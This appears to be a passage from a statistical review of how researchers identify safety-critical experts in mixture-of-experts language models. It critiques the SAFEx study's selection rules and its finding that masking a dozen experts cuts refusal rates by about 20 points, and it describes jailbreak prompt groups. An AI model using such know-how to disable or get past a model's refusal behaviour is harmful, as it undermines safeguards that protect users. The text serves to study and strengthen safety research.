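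A mild extra assumption tightens the bound. For each low-probability expert, we assume that the share of pairs in which both halves select it has a distribution with a single peak. With 50 pairs, the bound then falls from 8.1 to 2.8. Hofner and colleagues tested this version in simulations with 100 to 1,000 variables, and the average number of false selections exceeded the bound in only 1.2% of their settings.

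### Are noise experts exchangeable?

The router uses some experts far more often than others. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) examined a model with 397 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer. Typically only one expert per layer was never active, but the Gini coefficient of the load was 0.527, where 0 means equal use and values near 1 mean that a few experts take nearly all the load. Load can be even more uneven on a single kind of text. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3's load balancing penalty covers the whole training batch, so the router can still favour some experts within a domain.

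Noise experts that handle different shares of tokens have different chances of being selected. Suppose one handles 25% of tokens and another 1%, on harmful and harmless prompts alike, and a researcher measures both on 10,000 tokens of each kind. Even if the tokens were independent, chance would move the busy expert's difference score by about 0.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) and the rare expert's by 0.14. If selection requires a score of at least 1 percentage point, the busy expert is selected about 5% of the time and the rare one almost never.

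This can greatly weaken the guarantee. Shah and Samworth's proof shows that an expert with selection probability $s$ on a half-sample passes the threshold with probability at most $s^2/(2\pi - 1)$. Suppose a selector picks 200 experts per half-sample, all from a group of 400 busy noise experts that each have a selection probability of 50%. Each can pass with probability up to 0.31, so the bound on false selections rises from 8.1 to 125.

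A further complication is that experts in the same layer compete for tokens. The router picks exactly $k$ experts for each token, so the activation frequencies in a layer add up to $k$ and the difference scores add up to zero. If one expert gains 8 points on harmful prompts, the others in its layer must lose 8 points between them. Noise experts in that layer are then less likely to reach the top of the ranking than noise experts elsewhere. If most of the loss falls on one expert, a ranking by absolute value will select that expert too, even though it has only been displaced.

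Stability selection can also miss experts with similar functions. If the router alternates between two such experts depending on the prompts, each may fall below the threshold even though every half-sample selects one of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's definition also covers groups, so researchers could count how often at least one of the two is selected. For regression with highly correlated variables, *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) presents a version that assesses the subspace spanned by the selected variables. Its bound reduces to the standard bounds when the variables are uncorrelated.

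Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the original bound on two real biological datasets where they thought exchangeability very likely failed, and false selections still stayed near the intended level. However, they had first put all variables on the same scale. Difference scores have no common scale, so this result is only weak evidence that the bound holds for them. Kompella and Mahajan's correlation score divides by how much an expert's use varies, which should make noise experts more alike, though very rare experts would remain a problem.

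A permutation test would be more direct. A researcher could randomly swap the labels "harmful" and "harmless" within each matched pair, rerun the entire procedure, and count how many experts pass. Repeating this many times shows how many experts pass when the labels are meaningless. The test preserves the experts' real loads and the competition between them, so it doesn't assume that the experts are exchangeable.

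### Stable does not mean relevant

Expert A in the invented table handles about 60% of the tokens in every prompt, harmful or not, so its high activation frequency has nothing to do with safety. If the selector ranks experts by activation frequency on harmful prompts, A still comes first in every half-sample, and its selection probability is 100%. Its selection is perfectly stable, so neither a higher threshold nor more repetitions can remove it.

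Real models may contain many such experts. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined three MoE models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. They found a small group of experts that received most of the routing weight in every subject. They call this group a "standing committee" and associate it with syntax and the structure of reasoning. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) also suggests that some experts come to handle generic patterns such as grammar across tasks.

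A difference score removes these experts, but not experts that respond to wording. If "How do I" is more common in the harmful prompts, each half-sample contains the same imbalance as the whole pool, and an expert that responds to the phrase will score high in nearly all of them. Subsampling only reveals errors that vary between subsamples, so it doesn't reveal this one.

Something similar happens in regression. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, simulated data with five relevant variables and ten irrelevant ones correlated with them. Stability selection with the Lasso picked the irrelevant variables in 47% of half-samples on average, close to the 56% for the four weaker relevant variables. Adding random noise to the variables before each fit separated the two groups. The researchers attribute this to a side effect of the noise on the regression, so adding noise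 probably wouldn't help with a difference score.

Hofner and colleagues argue that a variable with an above-average selection probability is hard to regard as noise. This is reasonable if the aim is to find variables associated with an outcome. It doesn't help identify safety-critical experts, because an expert that responds to "How do I" is truly associated with the harmful prompts in that collection but may have no role in refusal. Beinrucker and colleagues state explicitly that the approach must rely on the selector to pick relevant variables more often than irrelevant ones.

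For experts, this trust needs evidence. Marbut and colleagues found that routing differences were poor predictors of the measured effects on refusal. So if "relevant" means that refusal depends on the expert, even the assumption that the selector is no worse than guessing may not hold. The procedure also doesn't measure refusal, so the bound can at most limit false claims of association.

### One pool of prompts

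All the half-samples come from the same pool, and two random halves share on average half of their prompts, so some of their agreement comes from this overlap. Nouraie and colleagues point out that subsampling one dataset doesn't by itself guarantee stability on new draws from the same population. Many paraphrases of the same request in the pool make this worse, because near-copies land in both halves of a split and the halves are no longer independent. Keeping each family of paraphrases in the same half would prevent this.

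The guarantee does not cover a pool from a different source, and routing can differ greatly between sources. *Training-Free Halving* measured changes in the distribution of tokens over experts, using a measure of divergence where 0 means identical. The divergence was 0.000032 when resampling within a single domain and 0.258 between encyclopedia text and computer code, about 8,000 times as much. The 64 most used experts in each layer overlapped by only 16.4% between those two domains, less than the 25% expected by chance.

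The comparison exaggerates the problem for safety research, because two collections of harmful requests resemble each other far more than an encyclopedia resembles code. The resampling also treated tokens as independent, which understates natural variation. But a ratio of 8,000 would still be large after substantial corrections for both. A selection can therefore look almost perfectly stable under resampling and still be specific to the text it came from.

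These results are hard to reconcile with the standing committee, because that study found that domains share their busiest experts, while here the busiest experts in one domain are little used in others. The models and the ways of grouping experts differ, which may explain the disagreement. Either finding is a problem for a list that rests on subsampling alone. If the same experts dominate in every domain, a ranking by frequency will select experts that do general work, and if each domain has its own, the list may not carry over to other prompts.

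### Threshold or intersection

Some methods keep only the variables that every draw selects. *Bolasso* (Bach, 2008) does this for the Lasso, using bootstrap samples (draws with replacement, each as large as the original dataset). Bach showed that, with enough data and a suitable setting, the Lasso almost always selects the relevant variables but selects each irrelevant one only sometimes, so intersecting the lists eliminates the irrelevant ones. *SAFEX* also uses an intersection, although it names stability selection as its inspiration.

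Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe Bach's method as essentially stability selection with $\pi = 1$. It works well if relevant variables are selected almost every time, but it discards many of them if they are selected only 95% of the time. The table gives the probability that an expert survives, assuming independent draws.

| Chance of selection in one draw | In all 10 draws | In at least 9 of 10 | In all 100 draws | In at least 90 of 100 |
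| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.37 | above 0.999 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.38 | below 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With a threshold, more draws make the decision more accurate. The 95% expert's chance of passing rises from 0.91 to 0.99, while the 80% expert's falls from 0.38 to 0.006. More draws under an intersection rule eventually eliminate both experts, so the length of the list depends on how many draws the researcher made. Bach's error bound includes a term for the risk that a relevant variable drops out, and this term grows with the number of draws. In his simulations, which used up to 256 draws, more draws always seemed to help because the Lasso hardly ever missed a relevant variable. Experts near the cutoff of a ranking are unlikely to be selected that consistently.

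An intersection can also make the final list less repeatable. Suppose 20 experts each have a 95% chance of selection per draw. An intersection over ten independent draws keeps about 12 of them. A second researcher who makes ten new draws also keeps about 12, but the two lists share only about seven experts. A threshold of nine out of ten draws would keep about 18 each time, and the two lists would share about 17.

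Researchers who use a threshold still need enough subsamples to estimate the selection probabilities. With 100 half-samples, an expert whose true selection probability is 90% can easily be selected in anywhere from 84% to 96% of them, which could put it on either side of a 90% threshold. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) recommends plotting the overall stability of the selections against the number of subsamples and stopping once the curve is flat.

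The survival probabilities in the table assume independent draws, but draws from one pool aren't independent. If each draw contains 90% of the pool, any two draws share at least 89% of their prompts, so an expert that survives the first will probably survive the rest. An intersection over such draws is much less strict than it appears, and the half-sample bound doesn't apply to it.

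## How does SAFEx select safety-critical experts, and what did it find?

*SAFEX* applies the intersection rule to activation frequencies, then subtracts one stable list from another to find the experts that make a model refuse. Zhenglin Lai, Mengyao Liao and colleagues, from Shenzhen University and ByteDance, posted it as a preprint in June 2025 and presented an extended version, which adds a fine-tuning repair, at NeurIPS later that year. They found that refusal relies on experts at a few particular positions in the model, and they call this "positional vulnerability".

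### Three groups of prompts

The plain group contains harmful requests worded directly. The researchers sampled them from public test collections, evenly across categories such as fraud and illegal activities. The jailbreak group contains the same requests rewritten to get past the model's refusal, for example by paraphrasing or changing the context. The benign group contains harmless requests from two of the same collections.

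Each jailbreak prompt is a reworded version of a plain one, so these two groups cover the same topics but differ in wording. The benign prompts can differ from the harmful ones in topic and wording as well as harmfulness, because they are not rewritten versions of them.

### From prompts to two lists

The researchers process each group separately:

1. They draw a random sample of prompts from the group.
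2. They run the model on the sample and calculate every expert's activation frequency.
3. They keep the $N$ experts with the highest frequencies.
4. They repeat this with new samples, and keep only the experts that make the top $N$ every time.

This gives one stable set per group. Call them $P$ for plain, $J$ for jailbreak and $B$ for benign. The researchers then define two functional groups:

$$\text{detection experts} = P \cap J, \qquad \text{control experts} = P \setminus J$$

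Detection experts are in both harmful sets, and control experts are in the plain set but not the jailbreak set. The reasoning is that a jailbreak keeps the harmful content of a request but often prevents the refusal. An expert active on both kinds of request should therefore help to recognise harm, while one active on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks should help to produce the refusal.

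Neither definition uses the benign set $B$. Expert A in the earlier invented table handles about 60% of the tokens in every prompt, so it would be in all three sets. It would count as a detection expert under the rule, even though it is just as active on harmless prompts.

The researchers' formula counts one expert per token. If they applied it literally, they counted only the router's first choice and ignored one of the two experts that Mixtral uses for each token and seven of the eight that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses. This could have changed the top-$N$ lists.

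### Can the detection experts recognise harm?

To check the detection experts, the researchers trained a linear probe on each expert's output, averaged over the tokens of a prompt, and tested it on a separate set of labelled prompts. For comparison, they did the same with five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions.

In all the models shown, the probes on detection experts had higher accuracy, precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags). The researchers conclude that these experts have a distinctive role in recognising harmful content.

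Another possible explanation is that the detection experts were chosen for handling many tokens and the random ones were not. An average Qwen3-30B-A3B expert handles 6.25% of tokens. If routing were independent from token to token, such an expert would process none of the tokens in a 20-token prompt about 27% of the time. An expert that handles 40% of tokens would almost never miss the whole prompt. If the researchers averaged only over the tokens that the router sent to each expert, many of the random experts' probes had little or no data. If they instead ran every token through every expert they probed, the random experts did not have this disadvantage. The preprint's description is consistent with either method.

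A fairer baseline would use experts that are activated equally often but are not on the detection list, such as those that rank in the top $N$ only on benign prompts. Even then, a probe can succeed by detecting style rather than harmfulness, because harmful and harmless prompts from public collections differ in style.

### What happened when the researchers masked the control experts

The researchers masked all of a model's control experts at once and measured the refusal rate on plain harmful requests. They also measured how often the unmodified model refused the jailbreak prompts. The third column is calculated from the number of routed experts in each model.

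| Model | Control experts masked | Share of routed experts | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change, points | Refusal rate on jailbreak prompts, no masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.20% | 93.6% | 71.6% | −22.0 | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 0.35% | 87.4% | 65.0% | −22.4 | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 0.29% | 85.2% | 64.4% | −20.8 | 52.4% |
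| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 0.78% | 70.8% | 51.2% | −19.6 | 47.0% |

These effects are large for so few experts, and they are probably not due to the choice of test prompts. All the rates are multiples of 0.2 points, which would fit a test set of 500 prompts. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval around the 22.0-point drop in Qwen3-30B-A3B would be about ±4.5 points, even if we treat the measurements before and after masking as separate samples.

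Masking the control experts removed between 24% and 28% of each model's refusals, so roughly three quarters did not depend on those experts. Whatever produces the remaining refusals is either spread over other experts or located outside the experts, for instance in attention. These figures support a weaker claim than the abstract of the published *SAFEX*, which describes safety behaviour as "highly concentrated" in the selected experts.

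The researchers also write that disturbing single experts significantly compromises safety. But the preprint only reports results for masking groups of two or more experts. Masking two Mixtral experts had an effect of about 20 points, which could come mostly from one of them or appear only when both are masked.

The jailbreak column also provides a check on the idea behind the control group. If jailbreaks worked by keeping the control experts inactive, masking these experts should lower refusal by about as much. The drop from masking was 82% of the drop from jailbreaks in Mixtral, 63% in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE, and 45% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. So in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which supplies the headline result, more than half of the jailbreaks' effect must come from something other than the loss of these 12 experts. Even Mixtral's 82% is only suggestive evidence that jailbreaks work this way, because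 two interventions can lower refusal by the same amount for different reasons.

The researchers also compared MoE models with ordinary (dense) ones, in which every token passes through the whole network. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 48.4 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but by only 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B, from 92.6% to 64.8%. The researchers interpret this as evidence that MoE models are more fragile. But Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token, while the dense model uses all of its roughly 32 billion, so the gap could also reflect the dense model's greater ability to recognize a disguised request. A dense model with about 3 billion parameters would be a useful third comparison.

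### One run without the repeated draws

The researchers tested the stability step once, on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without it, the selection produced 15 control experts instead of 12. Masking those 15 lowered refusal from 93.6% to 86.6%, a drop of 7.0 points, compared with 22.0 points for the 12 selected with the stability step. The researchers report that the experts selected from the plain group also differed considerably, and they give this as their reason for using the step.

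This result is the closest thing in the preprint to a control for the masking experiment. The 15 experts were also activated often on plain harmful requests, but masking them caused a much smaller drop. So masking a dozen frequently activated experts in this model does not always cause a 22-point drop. With 500 test prompts, the 15-point gap between the two results would also be far too large to explain by the choice of prompts.

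The comparison is much weaker evidence for the stability step itself, because it involves one model and one selection of each kind. A selection from a single ranking depends on which prompts were sampled, so a different sample could have produced a set whose masking lowered refusal by 3 points or by 20. A researcher could test this by building a control set from each individual draw, masking each set in turn, and comparing the resulting drops in refusal with the 22.0-point drop. Repeating the full procedure with fresh draws would show how much the 22.0-point drop itself varies.

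The size of the difference is also a little surprising. If activation frequencies come from a large sample, repeated draws should mostly remove experts near the cutoff. The single ranking was less stable than that, which suggests that the individual draws were small or that many experts had nearly equal frequencies around the cutoff. Near-ties seem quite likely in a model with 6,144 experts.

### The control set is not itself stable

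The control set is the difference between two stable sets, but it is not necessarily stable itself. An expert enters $P$ only if every plain draw selects it. A member of $P$ becomes a control expert if even one jailbreak draw misses it, because that miss excludes it from $J$. The control set can therefore include experts that all the other jailbreak draws select.

Suppose an expert has a 99% chance of selection in each plain draw and a 90% chance in each jailbreak draw. It is busy on both kinds of prompt and should count as a detection expert. With ten independent draws from each group, the probability that it becomes a control expert is

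$$0.99^{10} \times (1 - 0.90^{10}) \approx 0.904 \times 0.651 \approx 0.59$$

With one draw from each group, the probability of the wrong label would be $0.99 \times 0.10$, or about 0.10. The stability step makes that label about six times as likely for this expert. With more draws, the probability first rises, peaking at around 0.72 with 23 draws, and then falls.

The table repeats the calculation for other invented experts. The last column uses a stricter rule: a control expert must be selected in at least nine of ten plain draws and at most one of ten jailbreak draws.

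| Chance of selection, plain draw | Chance of selection, jailbreak draw | Control label, one draw of each | Control label, SAFEx rule with ten draws | Control label, stricter rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 24% | below 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% | 59% | below 1% |
| 99% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 1% |
| 95% | 5% | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| 99% | 5% | 94% | 90% | 91% |

The SAFEx rule gives the second and fourth experts nearly the same probability, 59% and 60%, even though the fourth is no longer used heavily under jailbreaks and the second's use hardly changes. The stricter rule separates them almost perfectly.

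The first row shows what can happen if jailbreaks have no effect on an expert. An expert with a 95% chance of selection in both groups still becomes a control expert 24% of the time. If a model had 50 such experts, about 12 would end up on the control list by chance. The researchers also found 12 control experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the figures in this example are invented, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that those 12 are noise. The example does show that a list of this length can arise without any real difference between the two groups.

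The calculation assumes independent draws. The researchers describe the draws as independent in theory, but they sampled without replacement from a fixed pool, and it is unclear whether two samples could share prompts. The ten-draw column is roughly right if the samples had no prompts in common, but if they overlapped heavily, the probabilities would be closer to those for one draw.

This would be easy to fix. The researchers could pair each plain draw with a jailbreak draw, take the difference each time, and keep only the experts that are in every difference:

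$$\bigcap_{k} \left(P_k \setminus J_k\right) = \Big(\bigcap_k P_k\Big) \setminus \Big(\bigcup_k J_k\Big)$$

Here $P_k$ and $J_k$ are the top-$N$ lists from draw $k$. As the right-hand side shows, this subtracts every expert that any jailbreak draw selected, instead of only those that all of them selected. Intersecting ten draws would still lose many real control experts (the one in the fourth row would be kept only 36% of the time), so a threshold would work better for both parts.

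The set difference offers another possible explanation for the result without the stability step. Requiring unanimous selection shortens the jailbreak list, so fewer experts are subtracted from the plain list. The 12 control experts may therefore include some that a single jailbreak ranking would have removed because they are also active on jailbreak prompts. Such experts probably do general work, and masking them could lower refusal by damaging the model's replies as a whole. Testing the masked model on harmless requests, and counting the replies that neither refuse nor answer, would help check this.

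### Is the difference about refusal?

Even a stable difference between $P$ and $J$ might not reflect refusal itself. The counted tokens include the model's replies, which contain more apologies in the plain group because the model refuses more often there. The control list may therefore include experts that merely process apologies, a weakness it shares with SteerMoE's list.

The jailbreak group also mixes refusals with other replies, because Qwen3-30B-A3B still refuses 45.2% of jailbreak prompts. If all replies are equally long, an expert that handles 20% of the tokens in refusals and 5% in other replies would handle 19.0% of reply tokens in the plain group and 11.8% in the jailbreak group. The second figure is still nearly twice the average for this model, so the expert could stay in the top $N$ for both groups and count as a detection expert, even though its activity depends entirely on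 whether the model refuses.

The result also depends on reply length. If other replies are ten times as long as refusals, the same expert handles 13.9% of reply tokens in the plain group and 6.1% in the jailbreak group. Because 6.1% is about average, the expert would probably drop out of the jailbreak list and become a control expert. A limit on reply length could therefore change the list even if the model stayed the same.

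Comparing jailbreak prompts the model refused with those it answered would avoid some of these problems, because both groups would be jailbreaks. Counting only prompt tokens would also remove the effect of differences in reply text.

The benign group could also have helped. *SAFEX* shows signs of the overlap that Siddiky and colleagues found between the experts most active on harmful prompts and those most active on harmless ones. A chart in the preprint shows the most active experts in each group for three models. In Mixtral, eight of the labelled experts appear under plain but not jailbreak, and five of those eight also appear under benign. The counts are two of eight in Qwen3-30B-A3B and none of three in DeepSeek-MoE.

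These counts describe the chart, not the control sets. For Mixtral, the chart implies eight control experts, but the researchers masked only two. This is probably because the chart shows only the most active experts from longer lists, and several of the eight appear further down the full jailbreak list. If so, the real control experts are probably nearer the cutoff, where the selection is least reliable.

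The researchers note that routing on benign prompts resembles routing on plain harmful ones, and they take this as a sign that the model behaves consistently when nobody is trying to deceive it. But the similarity also weakens the case for the control group. If plain harmful and benign prompts share many experts that jailbreaks don't use, subtracting the jailbreak list will leave experts that handle ordinary requests in ordinary wording. The model rarely refuses benign requests, so an expert's frequent use on both kinds of prompt is poor evidence that it helps the model refuse. Subtracting the benign list $B$ as well would remove these experts, though it could also remove general-purpose experts that refusal depends on.

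### What the preprint does not report

In the June 2025 preprint, the researchers don't report the number of draws, the number of prompts per draw, the cutoff $N$ or the number of prompts in each group. In an appendix, they plot the 200 most active experts in several models, but 200 is very unlikely to have been the cutoff for Mixtral, which has only 256 routed experts. Without these settings, nobody can repeat the selection exactly or calculate how many control experts chance alone would produce.

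For the masking test, the researchers measured refusal on "standard harmful queries" but don't say whether these were separate from the prompts they had used for selection. If they were the same, the reported drops in refusal could be larger than they would be on new requests. The researchers also report no error bars or repeated runs. The appendix lists a fifth model, OLMoE-1B-7B, but the preprint gives no masking result for it.

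The preprint's most important omission is a control for the masking experiment. It reports no results for masking 12 randomly chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, or 12 others that are activated as often as the selected ones. The slides for the NeurIPS presentation of *SAFEX* mention random experts as a comparison for the probes, not for the masking, but still present the masking experiment as a test of whether the selected experts "causally enforce safety alignment".

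The missing comparison, with randomly chosen experts disabled, matters most for Mixtral, which has a few large experts. A later project, *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), shows that this comparison is feasible. *MESA* introduces a training method that spreads responsibility for safety over more experts, and its slides describe tests that disable randomly chosen experts as well as tests that disable the top 5 or 10 safety-critical ones.

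## How is agreement between two selections measured?

*SAFEX* keeps only the experts that every draw selects, so its final list doesn't show how much the draws disagreed. To find out, researchers have to compare the lists from different draws. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of experts that two lists share divided by the number that appear on either list:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

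Identical lists have an overlap of 1, and lists with nothing in common have an overlap of 0. Two lists of ten experts that share five have an overlap of only 5/15, or 0.33, because the denominator also counts the ten experts that appear on only one list.

### The overlap of two random lists

Kompella and Mahajan select 10 of the 128 experts in each layer. If both lists were random, each expert on the first would have a 10 in 128 chance of being on the second. The lists would share 0.78 experts on average, and their overlap would be about 0.04 (they give 0.041). Two lists that share six experts have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43, which is the highest average overlap they found between languages. That is well below the maximum of 1, but two random lists would share six or more experts only about 7 times in a million.

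Two random lists of $q$ experts from $p$ candidates share $q^2/p$ on average, so the chance level depends on how long the lists are compared with the pool. Two random lists of 200 experts share about 6.5 if drawn from Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 (an overlap of 0.02) and about 156 if drawn from Mixtral's 256 (an overlap of 0.64). An overlap of 0.6 would therefore be far above chance in Qwen3-30B-A3B and slightly below chance in Mixtral.

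Two random lists of 12 experts, the number of control experts in *SAFEX*, would share 0.02 experts on average, so they would have at least one in common about 2% of the time.

### An index that corrects for chance

Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed subtracting the expected number of shared items and rescaling the result so that identical lists still score 1:

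$$I = \frac{r - q^2/p}{q - q^2/p}$$

Here $r$ is the number of shared experts. If two lists of ten experts share six, the index is (6 − 0.78)/(10 − 0.78), or about 0.57. Random lists of any length score about 0 on average. When Kuncheva compared ten random orderings of the same features, Jaccard overlap rose as the lists got longer, while this index stayed close to 0.

The index requires both lists to have the same length, which rules out comparing the 12 control experts in *SAFEX* with the 15 it found without the stability step. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, reviewed 15 stability measures, found that none had all five properties they wanted, and derived one that does. It works for any number of lists, of any lengths:

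$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\sum_e s_e^2}{\bar q\,(1 - \bar q/p)}, \qquad s_e^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\, h_e (1 - h_e)$$

Here $M$ is the number of lists, $\bar q$ is their average length, and $h_e$ is the share of lists that contain expert $e$. An expert on every list or on none adds nothing to the sum, and one on half the lists adds the most. The denominator is the average value of the sum when the lists are drawn at random.

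In the example, the six shared experts add nothing, and the eight experts on only one list add 0.5 each. The sum is 4 and the denominator is 9.22, so the result is again 1 − 4/9.22 = 0.57. The two measures give the same value whenever the lists are the same length.

Nogueira and colleagues call stability values below 0.40 poor and values above 0.75 excellent. They took these bands from a scale for agreement between human raters, so they are only a convention. Their method for calculating confidence intervals is more useful. In three simulated cases with 100 lists each, the 95% intervals contained the true stability about 94% of the time. But when all the lists come from one pool of prompts, the interval only covers stability within that pool. More resampling narrows the interval without adding any prompts.

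They also provide a test of whether two selection methods are equally stable. On four datasets, stability selection gave more stable lists on average than the Lasso alone at every setting they tried, but the difference was not always statistically significant. The same test could show whether the stability step in *SAFEX* makes its lists more repeatable, but it would require many complete runs both with and without the step.

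### Busy experts recur without any safety signal

Both corrections assume that a random selector would pick every expert equally often. In an MoE model, this underestimates the agreement expected by chance, because ranking by difference score selects frequently activated noise experts more often than rarely activated ones.

If only 20 of a layer's 128 experts are busy enough to reach the top ten by chance, two selections made entirely of noise would share five experts on average. The correction for uniform chance gives that overlap a score of 0.46, so noise alone would count as "intermediate to good" agreement by the bands above. The table compares the two assumptions for lists of ten.

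| Shared experts | Jaccard overlap | Index, all 128 equally likely | Probability of at least this many | Index, only 20 busy experts eligible | Probability of at least this many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 3% | −0.40 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.02% | 0.00 | 67% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.0007% | 0.20 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.78 | below 0.0001% | 0.60 | 1% |

Six shared experts are very strong evidence against chance agreement under the first assumption, but no evidence against it under the second. Real layers will usually fall between these two cases.

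Differences between layers cause the same problem when researchers rank all of a model's experts together. If the scores vary most in 8 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers, nearly all the selected experts may come from the 1,024 in those layers. Two lists of 200 experts selected from noise would then share about 39, compared with 6.5 if experts in every layer were equally likely to be selected.

### Shuffling the harm labels

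The permutation test described earlier for counting false selections can also give a realistic chance level for overlap. With matched pairs, it works as follows.

1. Divide the pairs into two halves, run the complete selection on each, and record the overlap.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "harmful" and "harmless".
3. Run the complete selection on both halves again with the new labels, including any subsampling, threshold or intersection, and record the overlap.
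4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about a thousand times.

The average overlap in the shuffled runs is the chance level. The share of shuffled runs that match or exceed the real overlap estimates how often chance alone would produce an overlap at least that large. Busy experts and favoured layers also raise the overlap in the shuffled runs, so the chance level accounts for them.

If the two selections use some of the same prompts, or translations of them, any pair swapped in one selection should also be swapped in the other. Otherwise the shared prompts can raise agreement between the real lists but not between the shuffled lists, which makes the estimated chance level too low.

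*SAFEX* already pairs its plain and jailbreak prompts, so it could swap the two labels within pairs and count how many control experts the full procedure still finds.

Like subsampling, shuffling the labels does not help with experts that respond to wording. It spreads a phrase such as "How do I" evenly over both labels, so the real overlap will exceed the shuffled overlaps even if harm plays no role. This is a realistic worry, since Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, interpreted hundreds of experts automatically and concluded that they specialise in narrow linguistic or semantic tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. One possible check is to run the selection on two sets of harmless prompts that differ only in phrasing. Experts that are selected again in this run are poor candidates for safety experts.

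### A fold test to copy

*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025; published in 2026 as *ExpertLens*) tested how repeatable its selection was before using it. The paper uses "expert" in a different sense, to mean a single neuron whose activity separates sentences about a concept, such as "cat", from other sentences. The test used GPT-2, which has no MoE layers.

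The researchers used language models to write thousands of sentences for each concept. They drew between 100 and 500 of these at random, added 1,000 or 2,000 sentences about other concepts, and listed the neurons that separated the two groups well enough. They repeated this eight times for each combination of sizes, with new random draws (folds) each time, then calculated the Jaccard overlap between the resulting lists.

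The overlap was about 0.8. It rose with every increase in the number of concept sentences, but the gains were small beyond 300, and 400 sentences gave about the same overlap as 500. Which language model wrote the sentences made little difference. Adding more sentences about other concepts lowered the overlap when the threshold for counting a neuron as an expert was strict. The researchers suggest that this happens because a larger comparison set is more likely to include related material, such as a sentence about dogs that also mentions cats. Harmless prompts that touch on dangerous topics could cause the same problem in a search for safety experts.

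The folds were also nearly separate samples. If a concept's pool held 7,000 sentences, on average two folds of 400 would share only about 23, whereas two random halves of a pool share half of their prompts. An overlap of 0.8 between selections from such folds is therefore much better evidence of stability than the same overlap between selections from random halves.

The researchers did not report a chance level for the overlap between folds. Picking neurons uniformly at random can hardly explain an overlap of 0.8, because each list would need to contain about 89% of all neurons to reach it. But neurons with unusually variable activity might still recur across folds, and repeating the selection with shuffled labels would show how often. The researchers did use shuffled baselines later, when they compared concepts. Of the neurons that were experts for all four members of a category, such as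 four animals, between 32% and 76% were also experts for the category. When the researchers assigned categories at random, the figure never exceeded 15%.

Researchers studying MoE experts could use the same design, with folds made of matched pairs instead of sentences. They should not reuse the figure of 300, because harmfulness is not tied to a single word and a rarely used expert processes only a small share of the tokens in each prompt.

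### Comparing whole rankings

Set overlap depends on where the list ends. If the experts ranked 10th and 11th have nearly equal scores, a trivial change can swap them, and Jaccard overlap counts this the same as replacing the top expert with the one in last place. Rank correlation avoids the cutoff by comparing the positions of all the experts. The most common version is Spearman's rho:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_e d_e^2}{p\,(p^2 - 1)}$$

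where $d_e$ is the difference between expert $e$'s two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove that it is the natural stability measure when researchers combine rankings by averaging the ranks.

Rho can be badly misleading for a short list of experts because it depends mostly on the experts outside the list. If two rankings of 128 experts are identical except that the top ten trade places with the next ten, rho is 0.994, even though the two top-ten lists have no experts in common. If both rankings have the same top ten but everything below is in random order, rho is only about 0.22. Rho is useful for checking whether the scores as a whole are repeatable, but a claim about 12 particular experts needs a measure of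 how much the lists overlap, preferably at several list lengths.

### Different experts, same effect

Two selections can also agree in their effects, even if they share no experts. For example, masking either one might lower refusal by 20 points.

Equal drops in refusal rate are only weak evidence that two lists of experts agree. With 500 test requests and refusal rates near 72% after masking, the difference between the two rates has a 95% interval of about ±6 points if we treat them as separate samples. It is more informative to compare which requests the model stops refusing. If each list causes the model to stop refusing 100 of the 500 requests, we would expect 20 to coincide by chance, an overlap of 0.11. If 80 coincide, the overlap is 0.67, and the two lists may disturb the same process. But the model may barely refuse some requests, so that masking almost any experts makes it stop refusing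 them. The baseline should therefore again be realistic, for example the requests the model stops refusing when researchers mask other experts that are used equally often.

Something similar happens in ordinary feature selection. Nogueira and colleagues simulated data with 50 relevant features that were strongly correlated with each other and 50 irrelevant ones. Two regression settings had stabilities of 0.34 and 0.98, yet both misclassified 14% of cases. Good performance is therefore no evidence that a list is stable. Kuncheva warns that showing users only one of many equally good subsets may mislead them, because specialists in the field will try to explain why those particular features matter.

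*Loss-guided Stability Selection* (Werner, 2022) builds several candidate lists from the selection frequencies and keeps the one that predicts held-out data best. This check is useful partly because noise variables can be selected more often than relevant ones in very noisy data. For MoE models, a researcher could test how well the routing of the listed experts predicts refusal on new prompts, though accurate prediction would not show that those experts cause refusal.

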